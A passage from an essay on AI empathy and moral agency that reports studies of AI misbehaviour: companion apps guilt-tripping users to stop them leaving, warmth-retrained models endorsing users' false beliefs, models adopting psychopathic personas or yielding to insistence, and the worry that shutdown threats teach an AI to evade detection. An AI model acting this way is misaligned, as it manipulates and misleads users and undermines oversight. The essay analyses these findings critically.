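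Kingson Man, who developed the idea with Damasio, also co-wrote the studies of food-sharing agents, which suggest that vulnerability and concern are separate. Agents driven only by their own hunger did not learn to share. In the earlier example, the reward for sharing was −1 + 4*w*, where −1 was the agent's own loss. If the agent had no hunger of its own, the reward would be 4*w*, which is positive even if the partner's hunger counts for very little. An invulnerable agent could therefore be more generous than a vulnerable one. Vulnerability might still help an agent understand others, since agents in the second study learned to read hunger in a partner's face from their own faces and energy levels.

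The comparison with human sociopaths is also loose. The clinical evidence that they understand feelings well but don't share them is weaker than people often assume. And a callous man usually harms others because he wants something, such as their money. A machine without feelings has no such motive unless its design or training gives it a goal that conflicts with people's interests. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* mentions one similarity, an intact instrumental rationality like that of the self-interested agent in economic theory. Even this similarity is doubtful, because some people with psychopathy pursue their own interests badly, like the man who ruins his chance of parole with a trivial theft.

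Crable also describes research by Roshni Lulla at the University of Southern California, but gives no figures. With a little prompting, language models readily took on psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian personas, while strongly prosocial prompts left them "kind of neutral". The result shows that it is easy to make these models behave badly. It does not show that they do so because they lack feelings, since if a model feels nothing, it also felt nothing before the prompt, when it behaved better.

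Making a machine vulnerable is also dangerous. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection, and a machine that protected its own "health" could have the same incentive. The machine might also suffer, and *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for this reason. Véliz won't count the machine as a moral agent unless Damasio's variables are real feelings, but if they are, its makers have created something that can suffer, and have done so to make it behave well.

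### Acting on reasons alone

A Kantian can reply that a moral agent needs neither shared feelings nor vulnerability, because reasons are enough. Semler uses this idea to defend her robot. If people can do something simply because it is right, moral motivation doesn't always come from pleasure or pain. She also thinks a desire needn't involve a feeling. A robot could desire that others be well off, and it might have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

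But Misselhorn points out that Kant would not regard artificial systems as moral agents, since they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with duty. She places explicit agents somewhere between a person who acts from duty and Kant's merchant, who treats customers fairly because it is good for business. The care robot responds to the man's need rather than its own profit, but it did not choose his welfare as its aim.

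Véliz gives the example of a killer robot that cannot become a pacifist after thinking about the effects of killing. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This is less obvious now that people argue with language models every day and the models often change their answers. But responding to reasons also means rejecting bad ones, and a model may change its answer just because the user insists. Even Kant's agent may not be entirely without feeling, since respect for the moral law is itself a feeling.

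### Holding fire

Even a machine that responded to suffering as a person does might not be responsible for its actions. Misselhorn discusses an argument by Alex Leveringhaus against autonomous weapons. The rules of war may allow a soldier to shoot a naked enemy soldier, but he may hold fire out of compassion. Leveringhaus thinks a machine would shoot without hesitation. If compassion makes the difference, a machine with a working version of it might also hold fire, sparing the enemy soldier whether or not the machine felt anything.

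But this would not settle who is responsible if the machine shot a civilian. According to Robert Sparrow, nobody may be responsible if nobody programmed the machine to break the rules of war, could have foreseen that it would, or had control over it once the operation began. Empathy could make this problem worse, because a machine's choices would be harder to foresee if it had learned its sympathies for itself.

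For similar reasons, Misselhorn thinks engineers should keep machines that learn morality from experience in strictly controlled laboratories. It is hard to tell when such a machine has learned enough, what it will do next, or how it reached a decision. Her warning applies to the robots that Charisi and colleagues hoped could learn morality through social life.

### Risks of sharing feelings and of modelling perspectives

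The two kinds of empathy also carry different risks. A care robot that shared its patients' feelings might spend all night with whoever groaned loudest, or become so "distressed" that it worked badly. A robot that only modelled patients' perspectives would not have these problems, but it might work out that it could get a lonely man to renew his subscription by saying it would miss him.

The most direct recent evidence about products people already use concerns manipulation. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular AI companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app used an emotional tactic to keep them from leaving, such as making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The study shows that simulated attachment can manipulate people,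 but it doesn't show that perspective-taking made the manipulation possible, because an app can use these tactics without a detailed model of the user's mind. The persuasion study by Moore and colleagues comes closer to testing perspective-taking, but their model persuaded people by revealing facts, which needn't be manipulative.

Evidence about partiality and distress comes from simulations and from models that researchers altered. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to answer more warmly. The models then made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad, much as a doctor might who can't bear to give a patient bad news. The retraining changed how the models talked, but the experiment doesn't show that they shared anyone's sadness.

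Anthropic's 2026 study is more relevant to distress, because strengthening a model's pattern for desperation made the model behave worse. But the researchers strengthened the pattern directly, so it is still unclear whether a user's desperation could also strengthen it. As for partiality, simulated agents that cared about their partners could be exploited unless they favoured some partners over others.

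Engineers can combine the two kinds of empathy. The care robot could give weight to a patient's welfare, as some of the food-sharing agents did to a partner's hunger, and use a separate model to work out what would help. It could also be built without a state of distress that it would act to end. Its designers could test this by letting it switch off its microphone and seeing whether it still went to the man in the bathroom.
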